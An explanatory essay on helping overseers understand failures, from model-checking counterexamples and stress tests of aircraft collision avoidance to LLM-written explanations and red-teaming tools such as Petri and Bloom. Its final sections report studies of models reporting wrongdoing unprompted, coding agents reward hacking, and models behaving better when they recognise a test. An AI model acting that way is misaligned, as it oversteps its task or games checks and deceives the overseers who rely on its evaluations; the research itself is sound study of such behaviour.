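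A language model could also turn a model checker's output into prose for the overseer. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tested whether language models get basic facts right, such as which action is best in a given state or whether the goal is still reachable. The model checker supplied the correct answers. The strongest of three models passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized one passed 70%, and the smallest did worse than random guessing.

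### Verifying the network itself

Network verification treats the network as a formula, without modelling its environment. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the tool searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input whose output breaks the condition. If the tool proves that there is none, the condition holds for every input in the region, including those that nobody would have tested.

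Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A network with two of them is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the property be that y is at most 0.8. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases. Within each case the formula is linear:

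| x₁ above x₂? | x₂ above 0.5? | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x₁ − x₂ | 1, at (1, 0) |
| Yes | Yes | x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5, as (1, 0.5) is approached |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 − x₂ | 0, as x₂ approaches 0.5 |

Only the top row can exceed 0.8, and the point (1, 0) is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm this by putting the point's two numbers into the formula.

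A solver can handle each case as a linear program, but every additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound search avoids checking every case. It first computes a rough upper bound on the output over the whole region. In the example, the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is too high to prove that y stays within the property's limit of 0.8, so the tool splits the region, say at x₂ = 0.5, and computes a new bound for each half.

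In the upper half, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5 and the tool can discard that half. In the lower half, the upper limit on y is still 1. The tool tries some points there, finds that (1, 0) gives y = 1, and stops. If it had found no violation, it would have kept splitting until every piece was safe or small enough to solve exactly.

The point (1, 0) is one of infinitely many violations. They fill a triangle with corners at (0.8, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), which covers 2% of the square. A tool that stops at the first violation can return any point in the triangle, and that point alone doesn't show the triangle's shape or size.

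To get a more informative answer, the engineer can ask for the violation nearest to a normal input. Suppose the normal input is (0.5, 0.5), where y is 0, and distance means the larger of the two coordinate changes. The smallest change that raises x₁ − x₂ from 0 to 0.8 moves each input by 0.4, to (0.9, 0.1), where y is exactly 0.8 and the property still holds. Violations begin just beyond that point, but none is the nearest because there is always another slightly closer. In practice the engineer asks for y to exceed the limit by some margin, such as 0.01, and gets (0.905, 0.095).

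As with the cart, which violation is nearest depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the two changes, every point along the triangle's sloping side is equally near. If it is the number of inputs changed, every violation is at distance two, because changing one input alone cannot raise y above 0.5.

The classic application is aircraft collision avoidance. In 2017, the developers of Reluplex, a solver for networks with ReLUs, tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear programs and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary.

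A counterexample for one of these networks is a list of five numbers, which an engineer can easily turn into a sketch of two aircraft. For a policy that works from camera images, the list would contain thousands of pixel values, and the resulting picture might look ordinary.

A bigger limitation for judging a policy is that this kind of counterexample concerns only one decision. It doesn't show whether the policy ever reaches the input, or whether a bad choice there does any harm. Gross's weight-writing experiments show that a policy's accuracy on single decisions can be a poor guide to how its runs turn out. On a taxi task, two networks chose an optimal action in only about 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but was certain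 to break a rule about how much fuel the taxi must have with a passenger on board.

### Searching for the most likely failing run

Some systems are too large or too secret for either kind of proof, but engineers can still run them in a simulator. The best-documented case is again aircraft collision avoidance. The older system, TCAS, follows a large set of handwritten if-then rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that even small changes to these rules had effects that were hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, designers specified how encounters tend to unfold and how to balance safety against needless alerts, and a computer derived the policy by dynamic programming, so nobody wrote its rules even though it isn't a neural network.

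*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, supplied as compiled software whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. They ran the software in a simulator with two aircraft, their sensors and their pilots. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Such a failure is almost always possible, because a pilot can do something absurd at the last moment, so the researchers looked for the *most likely* run that ends in one.

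Write xₜ for the random events at step t, such as a pilot's turn, and p(xₜ | sₜ) for how likely they are in the current state. The search tries to maximise the product

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

over all runs that end in a near collision. A reinforcement-learning agent does the searching. It plays against the collision-avoidance system by choosing the random events, and its rewards are:

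- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, so that unlikely events cost more;
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near collision;
- minus the distance at the closest point if it doesn't, so that near misses score better than wide ones.

The logarithms turn the product into a sum, as they did for the cart's most probable trace. Dijkstra's algorithm was certain to find the best trace for the cart, but here the agent can only try many runs and concentrate on the choices that have scored well. The agent picks the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the events, so anyone with the same software can replay a failure from its list of seeds.

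Manganaris and colleagues describe a "robustness" score, which measures how far a run satisfies or violates a property. Many falsification tools search for the run with the lowest score, and so return the most severe violation they can find. Adaptive stress testing instead treats all near collisions as equally bad and returns the most likely one, which is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

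Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters for near collisions, with 2,000 iterations of the search for each, and found them in 18. In the other 82, the search may have missed a near collision or there may have been none to find. Random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time. The 18% measures how often the search succeeded, not how often ACAS X fails, because the starting positions came from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters and the search steered each simulation towards a collision. In nearly six million simulated encounters without such steering, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.00017.

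An engineer sees each failure as a pair of plots, one showing the aircraft from above and the other their altitudes over time, with a coloured marker for each advisory. In one failure, the system issues a climb advisory to the first pilot. The simulated pilot takes five seconds to respond, and in that time the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the first aircraft climbs towards the other from below. The system later reverses the advisory, but the pilot's delay makes the reversal too late to prevent a near collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

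This is much easier to follow than a vector of five inputs. The accompanying likelihood is not as easy to follow. Its value for this run is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is a probability density. An overseer can use it to rank runs against each other, but would be badly misled by reading it as the chance of a collision.

Stress testing has since spread beyond collision avoidance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to look for inconsistent flight paths, so that developers could address them before deployment. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. Lee and colleagues mention that other researchers have used the approach to analyse the safety of autonomous cars.

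### Sorting failures into categories

Eighteen pairs of plots are still a lot to absorb, so Lee and colleagues grouped the near collisions by hand. They also searched 100 encounters with three aircraft and found 25 more. Some of the groups were:

| Pattern | What happens | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Badly timed crossing | The aircraft swap altitudes before a pilot responds | Usually combined with turns or other factors |
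| Fast turn and fast descent | One aircraft turns sharply while the other drops quickly | Very unlikely in operation |
| Flying against the advisory | A pilot first does the opposite of the instruction | Very rare, and ACAS X resolves most cases |
| Sudden manoeuvre | A level aircraft swerves vertically towards the other | Even rarer than the simulator assumes |
| Three identical climbs | Conflicting messages give all three aircraft the same climb rate | A known fault that developers were working on |

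The grouping helped engineers decide what to do. Earlier alerts could prevent some of the collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres, but they would produce more needless alerts in ordinary traffic, so the designers had reason to leave that behaviour alone. But the runs with identical climbs pointed to a specific mechanism that developers could change. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and with three aircraft the paired messages can contradict each other.

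Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, with the same starting encounter and seeds, and searched for cases in which only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near collisions that only ACAS X allowed. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 that only TCAS allowed. In one case, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X alerted too late, but TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and prevented the near collision. The comparison therefore showed that an earlier alert would have been enough, which the ACAS X run alone would not have shown.

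Grouping runs by hand takes expert time, and the groups depend on which expert does it. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) automated the grouping with a decision tree, which sorts runs through a series of yes-or-no tests. An ordinary decision tree tests single numbers, such as whether the airspeed is below some value. The tree in this paper can test whole runs, using temporal logic. A test might be F(advisory active ∧ pilot responding), where F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and".

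To build the tree, the algorithm searches for the question that best separates runs with different labels, with a penalty for long questions. It repeats the search within each of the two groups. Each final group is a category, described by the answers that lead to it. A simple dictionary translates the symbols into English, so the formula above becomes "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding".

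An engineer learns from such a description what the runs in a category have in common. But the algorithm selects features because they separate the groups, so a feature can appear in the description without having contributed to any collision. The researchers measured how easy the rules are to interpret by counting their symbols, which doesn't show whether engineers would understand a failure better after reading one.

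## The view that a counterexample needs a causal account

*Understanding Counterexamples with explain*, by Groce, Kroening and Lerda, lists the debugging steps that remain after a model checker finds a counterexample. Someone has to understand the error, check that it doesn't come from a faulty specification or assumption, find the fault and correct it. Model checkers generally leave all of this to the user.

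The case for causal accounts starts from the fact that a trace records only what happened, whereas "the aisle caused the crash" is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Removing steps from a trace can't add that information. In Frozen Lake, for example, the policy's correct move looked like a mistake when judged from the failing runs alone.

Someone who favours minimal counterexamples could reply that such counterexamples support one claim of this kind, since any repair has to change something in the counterexample. But the overseer still doesn't know which part to change, or whether changing it would be enough.

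### Removing one factor at a time

Lawyers ask whether a harm would have occurred but for someone's act. Engineers can put the same question to a model by removing one factor and running the verifier again. In the cart example, the removed outcomes have to go somewhere, so suppose they become safe arrivals:

| What we remove | Crash probability | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.134 | No |
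| Crashes in the aisle | 0.024 | Yes |
| Crashes in the corridor | 0.110 | No |
| Returns to the dock | 0.110 | No |
| Corridor crashes and returns | 0.09 | Yes |

The aisle crashes pass the but-for test because the violation disappears without them. Corridor crashes and returns both fail it, but the last row shows that they still matter. Either one, combined with the aisle crashes, is enough to push the cart over its limit, so removing only one of them does not prevent the violation. An engineer who checked the factors one by one would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

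### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

The table fits a short formula. Let x₁ be 1 if the cart can crash in the aisle, x₂ be 1 if it can crash in the corridor, and x₃ be 1 if it can return to the dock. The cart breaks its limit exactly when this formula equals 1:

f = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In the warehouse as it stands, all three factors are 1.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of factors whose values guarantee the result, whatever values the other factors take. It is minimal if no factor in it is redundant. The cart's violation has two minimal sufficient reasons, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. A *minimal change* is a set of factors that reverses the result when all of them change, with no factor redundant. The violation has two minimal changes, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

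Each sufficient reason shares a factor with each minimal change, because a change that left a whole sufficient reason untouched couldn't alter the result. Conversely, if a set of factors overlaps every minimal change, fixing those factors blocks every way of altering the result, so the set is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality in 2020 for explanations of machine-learning classifiers. A tool that has the complete list of either sufficient reasons or minimal changes can therefore work out the other list without consulting the classifier again, although the lists can be extremely long.

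The cart's sufficient reasons correspond to two of its minimal counterexamples from earlier. The set {x₁, x₂} matches the pair of traces, one through the aisle and one through the corridor, and {x₁, x₃} matches the three-state subsystem with the loop. So the complete list of minimal counterexamples contains as much information as the complete list of minimal repairs, which counts in favour of the minimal view.

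But tools normally return one counterexample, not the list. As in the example of the mirrors in the aisle, a repair that rules out that counterexample may still leave the cart over its limit.

### Actual causes in a trace

In a standard philosophical example of a backup cause, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it.

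Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles such cases with three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both occurred.
- With some of the other circumstances held at suitable values, the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
- No part of the cause is redundant.

In the story, Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is an actual cause. The definition has several versions, which differ in the values they allow for the other circumstances.

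Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, use the story to separate two purposes. Actual causation helps to assign blame, and it singles out Suzy. The minimal sufficient reasons are "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws". These are more useful to someone who wants to protect the next bottle, because that person has to stop both of them.

Beer and colleagues applied Halpern and Pearl's idea to counterexamples in 2009. Their method considers each value in a failing trace, such as "the brake is off at step 4". The value is a cause if flipping it makes the property hold, either on its own or after the tool has flipped some other values and the property still fails.

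Suppose that whenever a person is ahead, a cart must brake and sound its horn at the next step. In the failing trace, a person appears at step 3, and the cart does neither at step 4. Flipping the brake value alone doesn't help, because the horn is still silent. If the tool flips the horn value first, the property still fails, but flipping the brake value as well makes it hold. The brake value is therefore a cause, and so is the horn value by the same argument. The person's presence at step 3 is also a cause, because flipping it alone makes the property hold. Beer and colleagues mark such values with red dots on the trace.

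In a trace with hundreds of signals, these dots can save a lot of reading. Finding all the causes exactly is computationally hard, so the tool uses a fast approximation. Because the method uses only the trace and the formula, it is easy to add to any model checker, but the dots can show only which values conflict with the requirement, not why the controller left the brake off.

### The closest run that passes

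Another remedy compares the failing run with a successful one. Groce's *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* describes how the tool *explain* does this for C programs. Bounded model checking finds the failing run by solving a formula. The tool then constructs a second formula, whose solutions are runs that satisfy the specification, and searches for the solution most similar to the failing run. The differences between the two runs are the explanation.

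Groce derived the approach from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation. Roughly, Lewis held that one event depends on another if the first doesn't happen in the most similar situation where the second doesn't happen.

In an invented example, a cart's speed controller starts at 20 and subtracts 10 if the load is above 50. It should then subtract 5 if the floor is wet, but the programmer typed a plus sign. The final speed must not exceed 20.

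| Run | Floor | Load | Speed after load check | Final speed | Values that differ from the failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Wet | 30 | 20 | 25 | |
| Passing | Dry | 30 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Passing | Wet | 60 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

If distance is the number of values that differ, the dry-floor run is closest. It differs from the failing run in the state of the floor and the final speed, and these differences lead the programmer to the faulty line. If distance counts only changed inputs, the two passing runs tie. The tool might then return the run with the heavy load, and the programmer would start by inspecting a line that works.

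Kafounis (2020) also notes in *Fault Localization in Model Checking* that closeness depends on the metric, and compares several techniques on 34 benchmarks. The techniques measure distance between abstract states, in which a tool records facts such as "the speed is above 20" instead of exact numbers. Chaki, Groce and Strichman had earlier extended the closest-run method to abstract traces in *Explaining Abstract Counterexamples*.

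A tool can look for the nearest state in which a neural network's policy would act differently, even though the network has no faulty line of code to find. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this by exact search. It describes each state by a few factors, such as a taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. The search changes one factor by one unit at a time, queries the policy, and spreads outwards through states in which the action stays the same. It returns these states and the closest ones in which the action changes. Other researchers have generated counterfactual states for game-playing agents.

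When a fully trained taxi policy is about to pick up a passenger, the region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changes the action. When the same policy drives south towards a passenger, the region contains 125 states. A half-trained policy drives north in that situation, away from the passenger, and its region contains only one state.

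Elashkin and Grumberg read the single state as a sign of confusion and the three states as a sign of precision. Both readings are plausible, but they depend on knowing what a taxi should do, since the region is tiny in both cases. The search also includes states that the taxi may never reach, and it explains only one action, whereas a violation often builds up over many actions.

### Reasons in systems that never stop

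Frenkel and Rutman Moshe define sufficient reasons for reactive systems, which respond to inputs from their environment indefinitely. A set of inputs at particular times is a sufficient reason for an effect if every run of the system that agrees with the original trace on those inputs shows the same effect.

Their example is an unfair arbiter that controls access to a shared resource. Once user 1 has made a request, user 2 never gets access again. The requirement is that user 2 eventually gets access, and in the counterexample both users make requests at every step, forever. The trace contains infinitely many events, but a minimal sufficient reason contains only user 1's request at time 0. This reason explains the failure much better than the trace does, because it shows the engineer that user 1's first request is enough to lock user 2 out, whatever user 2 requests.

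Some effects have no minimal reason of this kind. Suppose the effect is that user 1 gets access infinitely often. User 1's requests at every step are a sufficient reason, but so are the requests from step 2 onwards, or from step 1,000 onwards, and we can always leave out more. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow a reason to be a property of the whole input sequence, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that there is always exactly one weakest property of this kind and show how to construct it.

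A drawback of the weakest property, which follows from the proof, is that it doesn't depend on the trace, because it consists of all the input sequences that produce the effect. In the arbiter example it can be stated in a short phrase, but in a complicated system it could be a large automaton that amounts to the statement that the requirement fails on the inputs on which it fails.

The duality also weakens, because although every minimal change to a trace still overlaps every minimal sufficient reason, a tool can no longer derive one kind from the other. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe attribute this to the system itself, which restricts the possible traces and has no equivalent for a classifier. Their prototype ran quickly on small benchmarks, with the systems and traces hand-coded into the tests.

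### The decisions that matter

If a Markov decision process has no fixed policy, the verifier looks for the policy most likely to fail and includes it in the counterexample. This policy can list an action for tens of thousands of states. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) reduce it to the decisions that matter in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*.

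They define the *importance* of a state as the probability that a run visits it, given that the run ends in failure. For the cart, the dock has importance 1, the aisle about 0.85 and the corridor about 0.18. The last two add up to more than 1 because in some runs the cart enters the aisle, comes back, and then crashes in the corridor. States that no failing run visits have importance 0, so the explanation can omit them.

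To estimate each state's importance, the tool simulates 10,000 failing runs and counts how many visit that state. It then labels each available action as good or bad for reaching the failure. The training set includes a state's labelled actions once for every failing run that visited the state, so frequently visited states carry more weight. A standard algorithm learns a decision tree from this set and prunes it as long as the failure probability stays within about 1% of the maximum.

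The trees are small. For a protocol in which devices choose their own network addresses, the policy lists actions for 60,463 states, while the tree has seven nodes. Brázdil and colleagues read the bug from this tree: two devices can end up with the same address if the conflict is detected too late. For a model with about 10¹³ states, far too many to fit in the computer's memory, the tree has 19 nodes.

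That model describes a protocol that should stop two users from accessing two resources at the same time. The tree shows which resource each user has to request and identifies one scheduler command as a possible cause. When the researchers checked this command in the source code, they found that it sometimes grants access when it shouldn't. The violation appears only after a later command. Brázdil and colleagues remark that this type of bug, in which the command that triggers an error is not its cause, is common. Someone reading the failing trace backwards from the end would reach the triggering command before the faulty one.

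The tree narrowed the search, but it took people who knew the protocol to finish the explanation.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain a *shield*, a filter that blocks a learned policy's risky actions. It defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. For the cart, taking the aisle once and then switching to the corridor has a risk of 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.165, while the corridor has a risk of 0.05. A shield with a risk limit of 0.1 would block the aisle.

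The tool explains the shield in three stages. One tree classifies the current state as safe, critical (some actions exceed the limit), dangerous (all actions do) or already unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows and under what conditions. If the user asks why a particular action is blocked, the tool builds a counterexample from the most probable failing traces that start with that action and draws it as a third tree. In one grid, moving north from one tile is blocked because the probabilities of these traces add up to 0.08, which is above the limit of 0.075.

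In these traces, every action after the blocked one is the safest available, so a reader can't blame a later mistake for the outcome. The second tree adds a contrast by showing which alternatives are acceptable.

For a three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree for it has 555 nodes, whereas the first-stage tree has 57 and the second-stage trees average 45. In the simplest motorway scenario, the single tree has seven nodes, and splitting it into stages does not reduce the size. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work.

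### Counterexamples in sentences

Trees and traces still look technical. In *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018) generate English sentences from the template "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩." An optimisation program chooses the critical subsystem and the sentences together, and minimises the number of sentences instead of the number of states.

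In their example, a warehouse robot must enter an area reserved for people with probability at most 0.3. The counterexample has six states, and describing them one by one takes six sentences. The program needs four:

- The robot moves south when north of pick-up area.
- The robot moves east when west of pick-up area.
- The robot moves north when in pick-up area.
- The robot stops when in human zone.

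The first of these covers three states at once. On larger maps, from 100 to 2,500 cells, three sentences were always enough, and the program took at most 33 seconds. A program that minimised the number of states instead ran out of time at 900 cells. On the 400-cell map, where both finished, the subsystem with the fewest sentences had 39 states, while the one with the fewest states had 19, so a shorter description can require a larger counterexample.

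The sentences are easy to read but can mislead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may not hold everywhere it seems to apply. For example, the robot might not move south in every cell north of the pick-up area, so an overseer who used the list to predict its behaviour could go wrong. The template also has no place for probabilities, so the sentences leave out the sensor errors that sometimes send the robot into the wrong cell. They describe the counterexample without giving its cause. Unlike a study with engineers at Bosch, this work didn't test the sentences on readers.

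### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write far more fluent explanations than a template can produce, but those explanations can give causes that the facts don't support. Researchers have begun to measure how often the explanations are correct.

Gross and Spieker test language models by grading their answers against exact model-checking results. The tests cover ten types of question, such as how likely the agent is to reach its goal from a given state, which action is worst, which of two states is safer, and whether every successful run must pass through a certain state. The tests focus on hard cases, such as two states that are almost equally safe.

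The strongest model, Qwen3.5, averaged 85%, but its scores varied widely by task. It scored 99% on a river-crossing puzzle, a famous problem with many published solutions, and 59% on a job-scheduling task. Another question was whether a set of states contains a dead end, from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. In the scheduling task and a dam-control task, Qwen3.5 answered this correctly half the time, the same as a coin flip. Random guessing scored 51% over all the tests.

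Gross and Spieker present passing these tests as necessary for a model to give reliable explanations. A model that passes could still give the wrong reason for a particular action.

Another method checks the text of the explanation. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, use one network to turn a verifier's output into English and another to reconstruct the output from the English alone. A program compares the reconstruction with the original, and the explanation passes if the reconstruction contains no false facts. The 420 test cases came from financial compliance procedures and included failing traces, lassos and proofs.

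Rodriguez and colleagues tried four commercial language models in all 16 pairings of writer and reader. The best result, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, was 76.1%. A specialised network with fewer than a million parameters reached 90.0%, but for many cases the system generated 37 versions and kept the one whose reconstruction recovered most of the original. With a single version per case, the small network scored 61.7%, well below the best language models, which also had only one attempt. The researchers say that language models could use the same selection method but that it would be slow and expensive.

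The small network's 42 failures fell into three groups. In 20, the text named the right states but assigned them to the wrong part of the argument. In 14 it left states out, and in 8 it misdescribed the structure, for instance by presenting a cycle as the path that leads into it. Most of the faulty texts contained only one wrong fact, which is worrying because a reader is less likely to notice one error in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

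The round trip checks only that the English preserves the verifier's output, so a plain list of the states in a trace could get a perfect score without explaining anything.

Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) come closer to judging the explanations themselves in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*. They asked GPT-5 whether smart contracts (programs that manage money on a blockchain) satisfied given properties. It had to justify each answer and give a counterexample if the property failed. GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 92% of 667 tasks. The researchers then read 304 of the justifications.

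| GPT-5's verdict | Justifications read | Free of logical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 273 | 271 |
| Wrong | 31 | 15 |

When the verdict was right, the reasoning almost always was too. But the researchers found no logical error in the reasoning for about half of the wrong verdicts, so an overseer who looks only for logical errors would miss those verdicts. That reasoning had other flaws, such as a misread property or an omitted step that was necessary.

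GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models probably do better. But even a better model's counterexample isn't evidence until someone runs it. Bartoletti and colleagues suggest asking for an executable script instead of a description. The same precaution suits any narrated counterexample. If the overseer receives the trace with the text, a program can at least check the trace.

### Do causal accounts depend on the modeller?

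A serious objection to all of these methods is that they compare what happened with an alternative that someone has to choose. The but-for test on the cart replaced aisle crashes with safe arrivals, which gave a crash probability of 0.024. Replacing them with returns to the dock would give 0.027. The conclusion is the same either way, but other conclusions are more sensitive to the choice of alternative.

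Whether the policy's preference for the aisle causes the violation can't be settled without specifying what the policy would have done instead. If it would always have taken the corridor, the preference is a cause, because the crash probability would have been 0.05, which is within the limit. If it would have chosen between the routes by flipping a fair coin, the preference isn't a cause, because the crash probability would have been 0.118, which also breaks the limit. The cart complies only if it takes the aisle no more than about 38% of the time.

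The other methods involve similar choices. Which passing run counts as closest depends on the metric. Elashkin and Grumberg state that their explanations are only as good as the factors the user picks. Rieder and colleagues let users supply the terms for their trees, such as the distance to the nearest hole.

Part of the reply is that minimal counterexamples also depend on choices, such as whether to count traces or states. A causal account at least makes the choice visible, so an engineer who doubts that choice can try another alternative and see whether the answer changes.

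The stronger part of the reply is that an overseer usually has specific repairs in mind. The company could ban the aisle, install mirrors or retrain the policy, and a verifier can evaluate each option exactly, given the model. The overseer can then find out which repair brings the cart below its limit without settling on a single cause. An accident investigator has a harder task because there may be no list of repairs to choose from, and the answer then depends on a judgement about what the cart should have done.

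## The view that red-teaming results serve overseers better

An engineer can make exact comparisons between repairs to the delivery cart because someone has written down its routes and their probabilities. Nobody has written such a model for a shopping assistant built on a large language model, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because its states would have to include everything a customer might type. Red teaming needs only the assistant itself, and the evidence is a record of the assistant's replies.

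Supporters also value human judgement of context. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that whether a reply is harmful depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer. A list of supplements for blood sugar may be harmless to a curious shopper but dangerous to someone whose mother can't afford her medication. A person reading the conversation can usually see the difference, but it would be very difficult to specify as a set of permitted runs.

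Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, adds that a case of a model doing something concerning is informative regardless of the model's average scores. A transcript of such a case shows that a failure is possible, as "dock, aisle, crash" did for the cart, and readers can follow it without training in logic.

### One audit from start to finish

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes an instruction in ordinary English. A language model called the auditor then sets up a scenario and talks to the target, the model under investigation. A third model, the judge, grades the conversation.

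In one case, Anthropic wanted to know when models report wrongdoing without being asked. The target model acted as an agent in a fictional company and was given a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the company's files. The auditor simulated everything around the target, including the user's messages and the results of any tools the target used.

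The judge scored the transcript of each conversation on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Petri puts the most concerning transcripts first for a person to read.

Anthropic then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 out of 1 for whistleblowing and GPT-5 about 0.25. When the target no longer had permission to act independently, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05, and the other models' scores also fell to or near their lowest. Scores fell less when the company's leaders were innocent. In some versions the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, and models sometimes tried to report even that. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

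This is the but-for test again, without a formal model, so someone who wants a causal account can get a rough one from red teaming, based on averages over simulated conversations.

Petri's first release covered 14 models and 111 instructions, and Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. A company that grades its competitors has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the move in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

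### How often does it happen?

Someone who reads only the most alarming transcripts learns little about the ordinary ones. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built *Bloom* to measure how often a behaviour occurs. A researcher describes one behaviour, and a language model works out in detail what would count as an example, then invents scenarios for an auditor to carry out. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score at least 7. Another model reads the scores and summaries and writes a report.

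To test Bloom, the researchers gave ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, the model was told to promote itself, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary version did so about as much. The written reports also recorded differences of degree. The report on a model told to bond with its users described "systematic and concerning emotional bonding", while the ordinary model showed only "some propensity" to bond.

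Bloom's rates are shares of scenarios that an AI system invented to bring out the behaviour, so they can't be read like the cart's crash probability. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that absolute scores depend on how many instructions could plausibly trigger the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary", and recommends comparing models with each other. In that release, each model faced 181 instructions from each of two auditors, and three judges scored the 362 transcripts.

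Some evidence supports trusting comparisons between models. Gupta and colleagues measured how much four Claude models favour themselves in decisions and got the same ranking as an earlier Anthropic evaluation, though the absolute numbers differed.

But the material an auditor receives can change a score drastically, as Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to look for reward hacking, here meaning a coding agent's use of an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. Judges scored the reward hacking from 1 to 10. In the two pairs of auditor and target where the score had room to fall, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the average from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving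 it only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of this rise.

The target in that last case was always the same model, so an overseer's opinion of it would depend heavily on what the auditor had read. This may also affect comparisons between targets. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered one target's sycophancy scores and raised the other's. Slater and colleagues treat this as a description of their data, not a separate finding, because each average comes from about 20 conversations.

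Target models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which roughly halved how often Claude models showed signs of noticing the test. But some targets then overlooked the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, which lowers their misbehaviour scores without making them safer.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor materials from real deployments. Measured realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. When Slater and colleagues tried the same materials, reward-hacking scores fell in three of four pairs, so it is unclear whether realism alone changes the results.

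### Can overseers rely on the judge?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar check on 80 examples, in which two judge models agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

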